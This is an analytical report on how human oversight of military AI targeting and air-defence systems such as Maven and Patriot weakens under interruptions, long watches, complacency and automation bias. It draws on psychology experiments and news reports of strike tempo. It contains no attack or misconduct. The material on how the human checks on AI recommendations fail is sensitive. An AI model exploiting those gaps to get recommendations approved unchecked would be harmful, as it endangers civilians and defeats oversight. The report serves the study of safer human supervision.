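# Reliability of Military AI Decision Systems Under Interruption and Degraded Attention

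## Which military decision systems are at issue, and where can attention fail?

Armed forces use software to sort sensor data, identify threats, rank targets and recommend responses. In most of these systems, a person must approve the result or at least has a chance to stop it. Researchers call this work supervisory control, in which a person monitors automated systems and steps in occasionally instead of operating them by hand. Catching the software's errors takes attention, and an operator has less of it right after answering a radio call or after watching a quiet screen for six hours. The software can also lose a data feed, run short of computing time, or work from records that were wrong from the start.

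Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the US military's main targeting and intelligence platform had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began, according to a senior Pentagon official. Another official at the same conference said that the platform had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about one every four minutes.

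### Three kinds of system

A decision-support system analyses information and recommends, ranks or drafts, but leaves the decision to a person. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven platform, puts Maven in this category. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) excludes software that controls physical systems, such as software that steers a missile in its last seconds or coordinates a drone swarm, because nobody is using it to make a decision.

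Automated air defence leaves much less time for decisions. The current example is Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile system. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, a draft chapter from the mid-2000s, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe two modes. In the semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In the automatic mode, the system launches unless the operator vetoes it within about 15 seconds. They write that crews typically left Patriot in the automatic mode, and they link that mode to the shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003. If the operator looks away in the semi-automatic mode, nothing fires and a real threat may get through, whereas in the automatic mode the system launches a missile.

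An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Patriot in its automatic mode meets this definition, but in practice air defence differs because a crew at the console can veto an engagement. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) cites the Turkish Kargu-2 drone as a weapon without this human check. The drone reportedly engaged retreating personnel in Libya in 2020 with no human oversight. The paper lists this case beside several strikes in which AI's role is doubtful, so it is better treated as an illustration than as an established event. Many drones with automatic targeting still depend on an operator. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in 2026 that an operator always gives the command for the final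 impact.

### What Maven takes in and produces

The fullest public description of the Maven Smart System is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Palantir, a data-analytics company, builds the platform, which puts data from many sources on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, including drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and written reports. Computer-vision models, which learn to recognise objects from example images, search the pictures and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. A user can select a box and see which aircraft or missiles are in range. An algorithm ranks these options, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order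 the strike and watch the result on a video feed.

Language models handle the text, about 6 million pages a day according to Pentagon officials cited by Defense News and relayed in UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*. Analysts can question the system in ordinary language. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish summary of BBC reporting, reports that the language models also helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors.

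Officials and Palantir advertise faster targeting with fewer people. Probasco reports that in exercises a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff behind it. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, says in Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and now takes one person four hours. Taken literally, that leaves about 14 seconds of human planning per strike, compared with about four hours under the older method (assuming ten eight-hour days). Sankar sells the product, and other staff may vet the targets before or after those four hours, so the figure gives a sense of the pace but doesn't measure how long anyone looks at a target. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing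 analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it gives no error rate to support this, and its figures cover only output and staffing.

### One recommendation, from sensor to weapon

When a satellite photographs a missile launcher at the edge of a field, data can be lost before any person is involved. Cloud can hide the launcher, jamming can corrupt the signal, or the link to the ground can drop. Engineers use the term degraded mode for operation with some sensors, links, data or computing capacity lost or impaired. TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, citing Reuters, describes a recent example in which Starshield satellite terminals stopped working on fast-moving platforms, hampering the drones that Ukraine uses to intercept Russian attacks. Officials disagree about the cause.

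The image then reaches the software, which has to divide its effort. Machine attention is how a system allots its sensing, processing time or input weighting among the things it could attend to (the term implies no likeness to human attention). A radar following fifty incoming objects has less time to search the rest of the sky. Misses are serious in Maven because people cannot go back over what the software passed by. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. If the vision model draws no box around the launcher, probably no one will ever look at that corner of the field. Human review can therefore correct false alarms but will rarely catch misses.

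Once the box appears, detections in XVIII Airborne Corps go live in Maven for the whole staff at once, according to Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. An analyst then has to confirm the label, and interruption and distraction matter most at this step. An interruption is an event that makes a person or a program suspend one task to do another and return later. For example, the analyst might take an urgent call about a different target halfway through comparing the launcher with older images. The resumption lag is the time between the end of the call and the analyst's first action on the launcher task. The danger is that the analyst comes back believing the comparison was finished. A distraction is irrelevant input that competes for attention without requiring a change of task, such as two officers arguing behind the analyst's chair or a chat window that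 keeps flashing.

The request moves up the chain of command. The commander may see a short summary and a ranked list of weapons, with the image one or more clicks away. The commander then depends on the analyst having examined the image properly. If the commander turns to another matter for twenty minutes, the launcher can drive off while the recommendation on the screen stays the same.

The last step before a strike is passing the target to a weapon. A Palantir representative gave Janes, the defence publisher, an example in which the platform sends a message over Link 16, a military data network, directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer. The pilot would only need to confirm by releasing the missile. The pilot is the last person who could stop the strike, but probably has the least information about the strike and is also busy flying the aircraft. A late or garbled message at this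 stage leaves the aircraft with an old target position, even if the decision to strike was correct. After the strike, analysts assess the damage and their findings go back into Maven, where a mistaken assessment becomes an input to later decisions.

In Patriot, the same sequence takes seconds, and most of it happens in front of one crew. The crew hardly has time to return to the task after an interruption, and a short distraction can use up all the time available for a veto.

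### How a person's check weakens

Workload is the demand of the tasks relative to the operator's capacity to perform them. Cummings and colleagues describe a simulation in which operators supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight performed worse with 16 missiles each than with 8 or 12. Sixteen missiles would be a lighter workload for two people, or for one person with better displays.

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A Patriot operator who notices a track has only the first part. The second is understanding that the track is a friendly jet returning to base, and the third is expecting it to descend towards the battery. After an interruption, the operator can lose the second and third parts but keep the first, seeing the same track without remembering why it was harmless.

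Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for rare signals over a long period. It tends to decline over time, which researchers call the vigilance decrement. A radar operator who would have spotted a small drone in the first half hour may miss it in the third hour, even with no interruptions and a very light workload.

Two other weaknesses, complacency and automation bias, come from experience with the machine, and people often use the terms interchangeably. Complacency means checking an automated system too little because it has usually been right, as when an analyst who has confirmed two hundred correct boxes stops opening the original images. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, as when the analyst opens the image, sees something that looks more like an irrigation rig than a launcher, and confirms the label anyway. A rule that forces the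 analyst to open every image deals with complacency but may do nothing about automation bias.

Either can lead to an omission error, which means failing to act because the machine gave no alert, or a commission error, which means acting on a wrong recommendation. A staff that ignores a real launcher because no yellow box appeared has made an omission error, and a commander who orders a strike on the irrigation rig has made a commission error. Patriot's automatic mode blurs the distinction because an operator carries out a wrong recommendation by doing nothing.

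### Three failures that look alike

Reliability is the probability that a system does its task correctly under stated conditions for a stated time. People often omit the conditions when they quote a figure. Pentagon data from 2024, reported by Military Times, put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, but below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are old for a system under constant revision, and CSIS writes that performance has improved a great deal since earlier exercises. Still, a commander who knew only the 60% figure would have expected about twice the accuracy that the system achieved in fog.

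Strikes and launches can go wrong for different reasons. The public argument afterward is usually over whether to blame the human or the AI, which doesn't distinguish between those causes.

In some failures, the operator stops checking and misses evidence of an error that was on the screen or a click away. A rested, undisturbed person would probably have caught it. In others, the software loses input because a link drops, or loses time because detections arrive faster than the processor can clear them, and the evidence reaches the operator too late or not at all. A more alert operator could not recover it, though a display that shows the age of each position would at least warn them. Sometimes the data were wrong from the start. The software runs as intended, the analyst checks its output against the database, and the two agree because both rest on the same outdated entry. According to Military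 Times, citing sources who spoke to CNN, this is how US Central Command came to use old coordinates for the February 2026 strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran.

Wrong data can also enter earlier, during training. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was correct about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. Daniel Simpson, the general who disclosed this, blamed the training data.

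Real cases can combine these failures. If a link drops and the map keeps showing the launcher's last position with no time stamp, the software has lost input, the operator has wrong data, and an investigator may later conclude that the operator failed to check.

### Programmed rules and learned behaviour

Much of what researchers know about operators and military automation comes from systems like Patriot and Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air-defence system. Both mostly follow programmed rules, in which engineers and commanders decide in advance which combinations of speed, altitude, heading and identification signal mark a track as a threat. If the system misclassifies a track, an investigator can later find the rule responsible. Such systems can still fail badly in situations nobody planned for, and Cummings and colleagues list this brittleness among the drawbacks of heavy automation.

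Maven's vision models learned to recognize launchers from examples rather than written rules. Probasco and colleagues warn that such systems are prone to fail in settings that differ from their training. For example, a model that learned to find flooded buildings in images of Houston might do poorly in Russia or Germany. Probasco reports that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps saw an algorithm get worse as the weather changed and had the developers improve it, but Probasco and colleagues caution that the decline is not always so easy to see.

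A Patriot console shows a track and its classification, whereas a language model can supply a paragraph of reasons, some of them false. CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Probasco works, warns that such invented reasons can make users more willing to accept a wrong recommendation. The models also change. Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven during the war with Iran, but by October 2026 the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC story republished by MyJoyOnline. Sankar told CBS that models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with openly published ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron, had taken over.

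The older evidence probably carries over in part. Interruptions disrupt people's memory of half-finished tasks whatever software they are using, and long, quiet watches are tiring with any machine. Findings on trust are a less reliable guide, because how closely people check a system depends on how often it errs, whether its errors follow a pattern they can learn, and how convincing its wrong answers look. A language model may differ in all of these ways from a Patriot battery, or from the model that replaces it a few months later.

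## What does an interruption do to an operator's decisions?

An analyst is comparing the suspected launcher with older satellite images when the phone rings. Psychologists call the seconds between the ring and the conversation the interruption lag, during which the analyst can still look at the launcher. The analyst then suspends the comparison and takes the call. Afterward, the analyst looks back at the screen, tries to remember how far the comparison had got, and checks whether anything on the map has changed. The time from the end of the call to the first click back on the task is the resumption lag. A short resumption lag doesn't prove a full recovery, because the analyst may still be reconstructing the situation well after that click.

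After recovering badly from an interruption, the analyst may repeat a step, skip one, or finish the comparison with an outdated position. Skipped steps have killed people in aviation. *Interruption Management and Recovery in Time-critical Supervisory-level Tasks* (Sasangohar, Scott and Donmez, 2013) describes a Northwest airliner whose crew never finished the preflight checklist after a call from an air traffic controller. Nobody noticed that the flaps were in the wrong position, and the aircraft crashed on take-off.

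### Why the old task is hard to find again

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, argued that an intention such as finishing the launcher comparison sits in ordinary memory, where it fades and competes with other intentions. They rejected the approach of early computer models of human thinking, which kept goals in a stack, so that the most recently suspended goal always returned first and intact.

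In their model every goal has a level of activation, and a person acts on whichever goal is most active at that moment. They calculate activation as

m = ln(n/√T)

where n is the number of times the person has sampled the goal (brought it to mind) and T is the goal's age, here in seconds. Thinking about a goal raises its activation and the passing of time lowers it. Because of the square root, a goal that is four times as old needs only twice as many samples to stay level.

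Suppose the analyst thought of the launcher 10 times in the 10 seconds before the call. The call lasted 30 seconds, during which the analyst thought of its subject 20 times.

| Goal | Samples (n) | Age in seconds (T) | Activation (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher, as the call begins | 10 | 10 | 1.15 |
| Launcher, as the call ends | 10 | 40 | 0.46 |
| Call, as it ends | 20 | 30 | 1.30 |

When the analyst hangs up, the call's activation is 0.84 higher than the launcher's. Both goals keep fading, and the gap narrows towards 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, because the analyst thought about the call twice as often. Waiting alone won't put the launcher ahead, but activation also fluctuates at random in the model, so the launcher will sometimes come to mind by chance.

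The short formula gives the launcher too high a value because it assumes that people sample a goal evenly over its whole life, whereas this analyst didn't think about the launcher at all during the call. Altmann and Trafton simplified it from a longer formula that gives recent samples more weight. The longer formula lowers the launcher's value to about −0.17 on the same scale. The model's default cut-off for recall is zero, so the analyst could not retrieve the launcher task unaided even if the call had left no trace.

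A cue on the screen can make up the difference. Goals also gain activation from cues, which are things the person associates with them. By the short formula, a cue that adds more than 0.84 would make the launcher the most active goal again. The analyst has to form the association before the call, by attending to the cue and thinking of the goal at about the same time. A half-drawn measurement line beside the launcher should work well, because the analyst was looking at it when the phone rang and will see it again afterwards. One yellow box among forty should be a poor cue, because it brings too many other tasks to mind. A marker that first appears during the call has no association with the task, though the analyst could still read what to do in a written note.

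The seconds while a phone rings are therefore useful, and the operator loses them when a caller cuts straight in. In 2002, Altmann and Trafton predicted that people would resume a task faster if they used the interruption lag to fix on a cue, and suggested that operators could learn to do this. At that point they had tested their model only on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Sasangohar and colleagues report that the same group's later experiments confirmed that preparation shortens the resumption lag, and that even a cursor left in place helps. More recently, *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* extended the mechanism to intentions that wait for a trigger, which would include an operator's plan to recheck a track once it starts to descend.

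### Fading or suppression

The mind might also suppress the launcher task to concentrate on the call, and then need time to lift the suppression. Psychologists call this inhibition. Mayr and Keele reported evidence for it in 2000 from people switching among three simple tasks. Participants were slower to return to a task they had left one turn earlier than to one they had left longer ago. Altmann and Trafton replied that goals have no special staying power in memory, so the mind does not need to suppress them, but they admitted that their model could not explain the slow return.

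The two accounts lead to opposite predictions about how easily a person can repeat the last thing they did before the interruption. Repeating it should be unusually hard if the mind suppressed it, but unusually easy if it is only fading, because some activation is left over.

*Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* (Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues, 2023) reports three online experiments on whether people inhibit a judgement when they are interrupted, which would slow them when they return to it. Each experiment analysed 48 participants, mostly women in their early twenties. They judged digits in a fixed order, by colour, by whether the number was odd or even, and by whether it was above or below five. Sometimes an oversized digit appeared before the third judgement and required a different decision. In some blocks, the third judgement repeated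 the one made just before the interruption. Participants were faster when it repeated, by 138, 159 and 201 milliseconds in the three experiments, the opposite of what inhibition predicts.

This is fairly good evidence that people don't suppress the last step they did. Hirsch and colleagues caution that people might still suppress the task as a whole. Their uninterrupted trials also included immediate repetitions, which had reduced the signs of inhibition in earlier work. If they are right about the last step, an operator returning from a call is more likely to repeat that step unintentionally than to suppress it.

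Fading can't be the full explanation either. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) interrupted people who were solving the Tower of London puzzle. Participants took longer to resume a goal the longer it had been suspended, as expected if goals fade, but they also took longer after more complex interruptions. A call that demands hard thinking may therefore disrupt an operator more than an easy call of the same length.

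### A few seconds are enough

In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) looked at how short an interruption can be and still cause errors. They taught 300 undergraduates a cycle of seven steps whose initials spell UNRAVEL. Each step was a quick choice about a letter and a digit on the screen. At U, for instance, participants said whether a character was underlined or italic, and at N whether the letter was near to or far from the start of the alphabet. The display did not indicate which step came next. Every six steps on average, the task disappeared until participants typed a few characters.

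When the typing interruption lasted 4.4 seconds on average, participants chose the wrong step 5.8% of the time on their return, compared with 1.8% on later steps. When it lasted 2.8 seconds, they did so 4.3% of the time, compared with 2.0%. These errors rose only on the first step back. Participants who chose the right step answered it as accurately as ever, so the interruptions made people lose their place but did not impair their judgement on each item. A correct first step took slightly longer after the longer interruptions (3.04 seconds instead of 2.73), with no reliable delay after the shorter ones. An operator in the same position, or a supervisor watching, might therefore see no sign of the error.

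Memory decay alone does not easily explain the 2.8-second result. One step of the task took about as long as the interruption, so participants' memory of their place had no more time to fade than during ordinary work, yet the error rate doubled. Altmann and colleagues think that each step normally helps people recall the next, and that even a brief shift of attention disrupts this process.

After an interruption, students repeated the step they had just done more often than they skipped one, although the difference was reliable only with the longer interruptions. When they worked without interruption, they skipped steps more often than they repeated them. The repetitions after interruptions fit the leftover activation that Hirsch's group found. The students made both kinds of error, but the consequences on the launcher would differ. Repeating a check would waste some time, while skipping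 one would let an unchecked label through.

Most earlier studies found that interruptions made people slower but not less accurate. Altmann and colleagues suggest that many of those studies used richer displays, which let participants take time to work out where they were in the task. Maven's map is also a rich display, so an analyst with a minute to spare may lose only time. A Patriot operator with only seconds to veto a launch may have to either respond late or risk a mistake.

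### When the scene changes during the absence

The UNRAVEL task, like a report or a still photograph, does not change while the person is away. The person's memory of it remains correct, and they only have to retrieve it. An air picture keeps changing, so an operator can remember the old scene perfectly and still be wrong about the present one. The cue the operator associated with the task may have moved or left the screen. Another aircraft may also have become more urgent, so the suspended task may no longer be the one to do first.

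People are also poor at noticing what has changed. Sasangohar and colleagues cite experiments in which a flicker of the screen made observers miss substantial changes, an effect called change blindness. An operator who looks away to take a phone call stops watching the screen for much longer than a flicker.

Labonté and Vachon (2021), in *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions*, tested how interruptions affect people's ability to track moving objects. In the study, 110 students and employees of a Canadian university watched 12 dots drift across a screen and kept track of the five red ones. The dots then either stopped at once or kept moving out of sight for 5, 15 or 30 seconds while participants checked arithmetic problems. When the dots reappeared, they were all black, and participants had to pick out the five targets.

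With each increase in the length of the interruption, participants became less accurate and took longer to resume the task. After a 30-second interruption, they found an average of 2.53 of the five targets, compared with 2.08 expected from guessing. Even the fastest dots moved only 360 pixels in that time, on a display 1,200 pixels wide.

Tracks would usually be easier to tell apart on a real radar display because they carry labels, but the labels don't show what the operator had concluded about each one. The experiment is best read as showing how little people can follow in their heads once they stop watching.

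Labonté and Vachon also tested each participant's working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while doing something else) and speed at visual search. People with better working memory were more accurate after interruptions of every length, including 30 seconds, and people who were faster at visual search resumed faster after interruptions of 15 and 30 seconds. Operators therefore seem to use both their memory of the old scene and a search of the current one. This supports only half of one theory, which holds that people must rebuild the picture by looking because memory of the old scene becomes useless in a changing task. The two abilities together explained only about 6% of the differences in resumption lag after the longer interruptions, so armed forces could not solve the problem by selecting operators on such tests.

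### Air traffic control graduates

*Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with the volunteers closest to military operators, all men who had just finished their training in China and had not yet worked as controllers. In the first experiment, 44 of them each guided five simulated aircraft to a landing. For half of the participants, a phone rang as the third aircraft began its final approach, and they had to answer it and pass on a message, which took about 15 seconds. Participants had to keep aircraft at the same height at least three miles apart. The aircraft entered at 250 knots, and two flying head-on at that speed would get about two nautical miles closer during the call.

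The interrupted group scored 73.2 for situation awareness and the other group 86.4, a large difference, but the participants were rating themselves. The score is a person's rating of their understanding, minus the demand on their attention, plus the attention they had available. A controller who understood the traffic just as well but felt busier would score lower, so some of the 13 points may reflect workload instead of poorer understanding. Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, contrasts such self-ratings with the objective method of freezing the simulation and questioning the operator about it. Zhou and colleagues decided against that method partly because the freezes would disrupt the task. They report no count of near-collisions or landing errors, which would have shown whether the interrupted group controlled the traffic worse.

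The second experiment used 80 new graduates and compared two kinds of interruption. Half did the radar task and half talked to a simulated pilot by radio. The interruption was either the phone call or a picture puzzle, in which participants had 15 seconds to find nine heads hidden in a drawing of a tree. On the radar task, participants scored lower after the puzzle (50.3) than after the call (72.3). On the radio task, they scored higher after the puzzle (74.5) than after the call (66.5). The 72.3 and 66.5 are calculated from averages reported in the study.

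An interruption thus did more harm when it used the same sense as the main task. A difference in difficulty would not explain this pattern, because a puzzle harder than the phone message should have done more harm on the radio task as well. Every group was interrupted, so the experiment can't show how much harm each kind of interruption did compared with none. The result suggests that, for an analyst working at a map, a chat window that pops up on the same screen may do more harm than a spoken message of the same length.

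### Interruptions worth having

In most of these experiments, the interruptions were tasks such as typing random letters or doing sums, which participants could have ignored without hurting their main task. In a command post, a call that interrupts the launcher comparison may bring news that friendly troops have moved into the field. Sasangohar and colleagues stress that interruptions often give supervisors information they need for their current decision, sometimes immediately. A commander who blocked every call would keep their train of thought but might miss such information and approve the wrong strike.

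Interruptions may harm operators' decisions less if operators have some control over the timing. McFarlane, whose work Sasangohar and colleagues review, compared four ways of interrupting people during a simulated emergency-response task. An interruption could arrive immediately, come with a warning that let the person put it off, go through an intermediary such as a handheld device, or wait for a fixed interval. People performed best overall when they could put the interruption off, though they dealt with the new matter slightly sooner when it arrived immediately. Being able to delay is probably better for an analyst who has several minutes to decide, but an air-defence crew could use up most of its veto time deciding whether to take the message.

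The wider evidence is mixed on whether it helps operators to control when they are interrupted. Altmann and Trafton cite earlier work in which this control made no difference. They suspect the participants had found ways to work around the interruptions, which hid the effect. Other researchers found that interruptions did less harm between tasks than in the middle of one. Sasangohar and colleagues doubt that this helps much in command and control, where the work is continuous with few clear breaks.

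Interruptions don't always harm the decision. In *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process*, people who were interrupted before making a choice gathered information in the same pattern as before, and their choices were no worse overall. They seem to have remembered part of what they had already seen and built on it. Of the experiments described here, this one measured decision quality most directly, and it found the least harm. According to work cited by Altmann and colleagues, an interruption may even reduce errors on a long, monotonous watch, because the operator has to re-engage with the task afterwards.

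### From student volunteers to military crews

None of the experiments whose figures are given here tested serving military operators, and no lives depended on the answers. The basic finding probably still applies to military operators, because people lost their place or their picture of the scene in tasks as different as judging letters and tracking dots, and nothing about military training suggests that soldiers have a different kind of memory. A few seconds away can probably make a trained operator lose their place in a procedure, and 30 seconds away from a moving scene can probably leave them remembering little of it.

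Nobody can turn the 5.8% error rate from UNRAVEL into a rate for targeting cells, because real operators and real interruptions differ from those in the experiments in ways that push the rate in opposite directions. Experienced operators may lose less than students do. Researchers cited by Sasangohar and colleagues argue that experts organise what they know about a task in ways that make it easier to store and retrieve, and Zhou and colleagues chose new graduates partly because they expected them to be more vulnerable than experienced controllers. But real interruptions can also be far longer than any in these experiments, and they may come one after another, each taking time from the review of other targets.

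The experiments also never required participants to accept or reject recommendations from software that was sometimes wrong. The nearest evidence comes from simulated missions in which commanders supervised a team operating drones. Sasangohar found in 2009 that a tool showing commanders what they had missed helped them recover faster from interruptions and decide more accurately, which implies that interruptions had made their decisions less accurate. A direct test would be to interrupt trained analysts halfway through checking a label that the software had got wrong, and count how many approved it.

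## Why do operators miss the errors of a system that is usually right?

Even without interruptions, an analyst can approve a wrong label. The cause may be the vigilance decrement, complacency or automation bias, which arise under different conditions.

A long watch is enough to cause a vigilance decrement, with or without advice from a machine. Complacency depends on the machine's record and on the operator's other tasks. Automation bias can appear at the first recommendation of the day, even in an operator who is fresh and has looked at all the information. Researchers often count only the missed errors, which isn't enough to identify the cause.

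### Long watches

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before starting to miss them. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had servicemen watch a blank clock face for two hours. A pointer moved one step each second and occasionally jumped two steps at once. The men had to report the double jumps, and they missed noticeably more after the first half hour than during it.

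Researchers still disagree about the cause, and Wohleber et al. (2019) describe two positions. Hancock blames the displays in typical laboratory tests, which bore people and leave them feeling that they control nothing, and which real consoles may not resemble. Warm and his colleagues reply that automation turns an active controller into a monitor, which makes a vigilance decrement more likely however good the display is. If Hancock is right, a better console could solve most of the problem, whereas on Warm's view the job itself would have to change. Warm's group found a vigilance decrement in a 2005 study of drone operation, but this supports their view only modestly because a drone console can be dull too.

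Operators can lose attention and still perform well. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) had people supervise several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The software did most of the work and needed the operator only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted almost half the time and found it harder to concentrate as the hours passed. Yet four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the session. The second-best scored only 1% below the best by checking the screen periodically and ignoring it in between.

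This strategy suits a system that prompts the operator for input. The participants were responding to events that the system generated, not watching for mistakes that it failed to report. An operator who looks up every few minutes could handle the prompts well and still miss a wrong label that nobody had flagged.

### Poorer detection or a higher bar

Signal detection theory distinguishes two reasons an operator might miss an error. The operator may have become worse at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, or may be as good at this as before but want stronger evidence before objecting.

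Suppose each label yields some amount of evidence that it is wrong, such as an odd shadow or a missing wheel. Among correct labels the amount averages zero. Among wrong labels it averages d′ (said "d-prime"), which measures the analyst's sensitivity. In both groups the evidence varies along a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. The analyst objects whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off, λ. This gives

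share of wrong labels caught = Φ(d′ − λ)

share of correct labels rejected = Φ(−λ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A researcher can work backwards from the two shares to the sensitivity: d′ = z(caught) − z(rejected), where z reverses Φ.

The sensible place for the cut-off depends on how often the software is wrong. If p is the share of labels that are wrong, and both kinds of mistake cost the same, the analyst makes the fewest mistakes with

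λ = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/p]/d′

The table applies this to an invented analyst. In the second row, the analyst is tired and less sensitive but keeps the old cut-off. In the third, the analyst is rested and works with better software.

| Situation | d′ | Cut-off (λ) | Wrong labels caught | Correct labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested, 1 label in 5 wrong | 2 | 1.69 | 62% | 4.5% |
| Tired, 1 label in 5 wrong | 1 | 1.69 | 24% | 4.5% |
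| Rested, 1 label in 50 wrong | 2 | 2.95 | 17% | 0.2% |

Tiredness and better software both make the analyst miss a larger share of errors. As the last column shows, the tired analyst still rejects as many correct labels as before, while the analyst with better software rejects hardly any. An investigator who counts only missed errors therefore could not tell whether an analyst needs rest or has stopped objecting to doubtful labels.

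### Why better software can lower the catch rate

The analyst in the third row is being careful and rational. Suppose the evidence against a label has strength 2, the average for a wrong label. If one label in five is wrong, a label with this much evidence against it has a 65% chance of being wrong. If one in fifty is wrong, the chance is only 13%, because the evidence more often comes from an unusual photograph of a real launcher. An analyst who objected in the second case would usually be mistaken, and would soon learn to let such labels pass.

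So the share of errors that the analyst catches can fall from 62% to 17% because the software improved. Fewer errors get through in total, since the software makes far fewer, but a commander who expects human review to catch most of the remaining errors would be badly wrong.

The stakes should lower the analyst's cut-off for rejecting a label. If approving a wrong target is ten times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the best cut-off with the better software is 1.79, and the analyst catches 58% of the errors while rejecting 3.6% of the correct labels. Whether real analysts weigh the two mistakes this way depends partly on which ones their superiors notice. Rejecting a genuine target may bring a complaint the same day, while a wrong approval may never be discovered.

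The cut-off can also go out of date. An analyst who learned it in clear weather may keep using it in fog, where Maven's accuracy fell by about half, according to the Pentagon's 2024 figures. The analyst would still catch only 17% of the errors, while the software would be making many more of them.

All of this assumes that the analyst examines every image. Suppose the analyst with the older software opens only three images in ten and approves the rest unseen. The catch rate then falls to 19%, and the share of correct labels rejected falls to 1.4%. These figures are similar to those of an analyst with a higher cut-off, although the cause is complacency. An investigator needs a record of what the analyst opened or looked at to tell complacency from a higher cut-off.

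### Steady machines and busy operators

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to detect any it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

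After about 20 minutes, participants whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. Everyone spent the same time on the task, so an ordinary vigilance decrement can't explain the difference. Participants detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the routine's reliability varied, so the failures weren't hard to see. When they also had to manage steering and fuel, those with the constant routine apparently stopped attending to it because they thought they knew how it would behave.

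The experiment compared constant with changing reliability, and the constant group included people whose routine performed poorly throughout. It therefore supports the idea that people pay less attention to predictable automation, but it doesn't directly test whether rarer errors are harder to catch. Even so, people often take it as proof that operators stop checking highly reliable machines.

The 2010 review of later experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reached a similar view of the cause. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't remove it. In a targeting cell, the number of other tasks an analyst has may therefore matter as much as the analyst's opinion of the software. A unit that uses the time saved by automation to give each analyst more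 targets creates the conditions in which people stop checking.

### Following the aid against the gauges

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed results for what appears to be the same experiment.

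Eighty undergraduates kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Over eight trials of about eight minutes each, they had to press a button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students with the aid knew that it could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

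Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students with only the gauges missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. The comparison shows that the aid caused most of these omission errors.

Wrong instructions had an even larger effect. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six, although a gauge or the map contradicted each one. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six. These commission errors have no comparison group, because students without an aid received no instructions. The study also can't separate complacency from automation bias, because it didn't establish whether students failed to look at the gauges or looked and believed the aid anyway.

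Over all 100 events, students with the aid did better than those without it, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7. The abstract of the 1999 paper, however, reports that people without the aid outperformed those with it, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the findings as an alarm about cockpit design. The aid helped with the many events it got right and did harm on the few it got wrong. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how serious those few errors are. Every event counted the same for the students, but a strike on a school is far more serious than a missed gauge reading.

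Skitka then tested whether a second person would help. In an experiment with 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs, with the second member of each pair also doing multiplication problems. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events. Having a partner made no significant difference, and neither did training about the two kinds of error or putting the word "Verify" on every instruction. A reminder attached to an instruction can't help when the aid gives no instruction. Requiring two signatures on each Maven detection would leave the same gap, because a launcher the software missed would produce no detection to sign.

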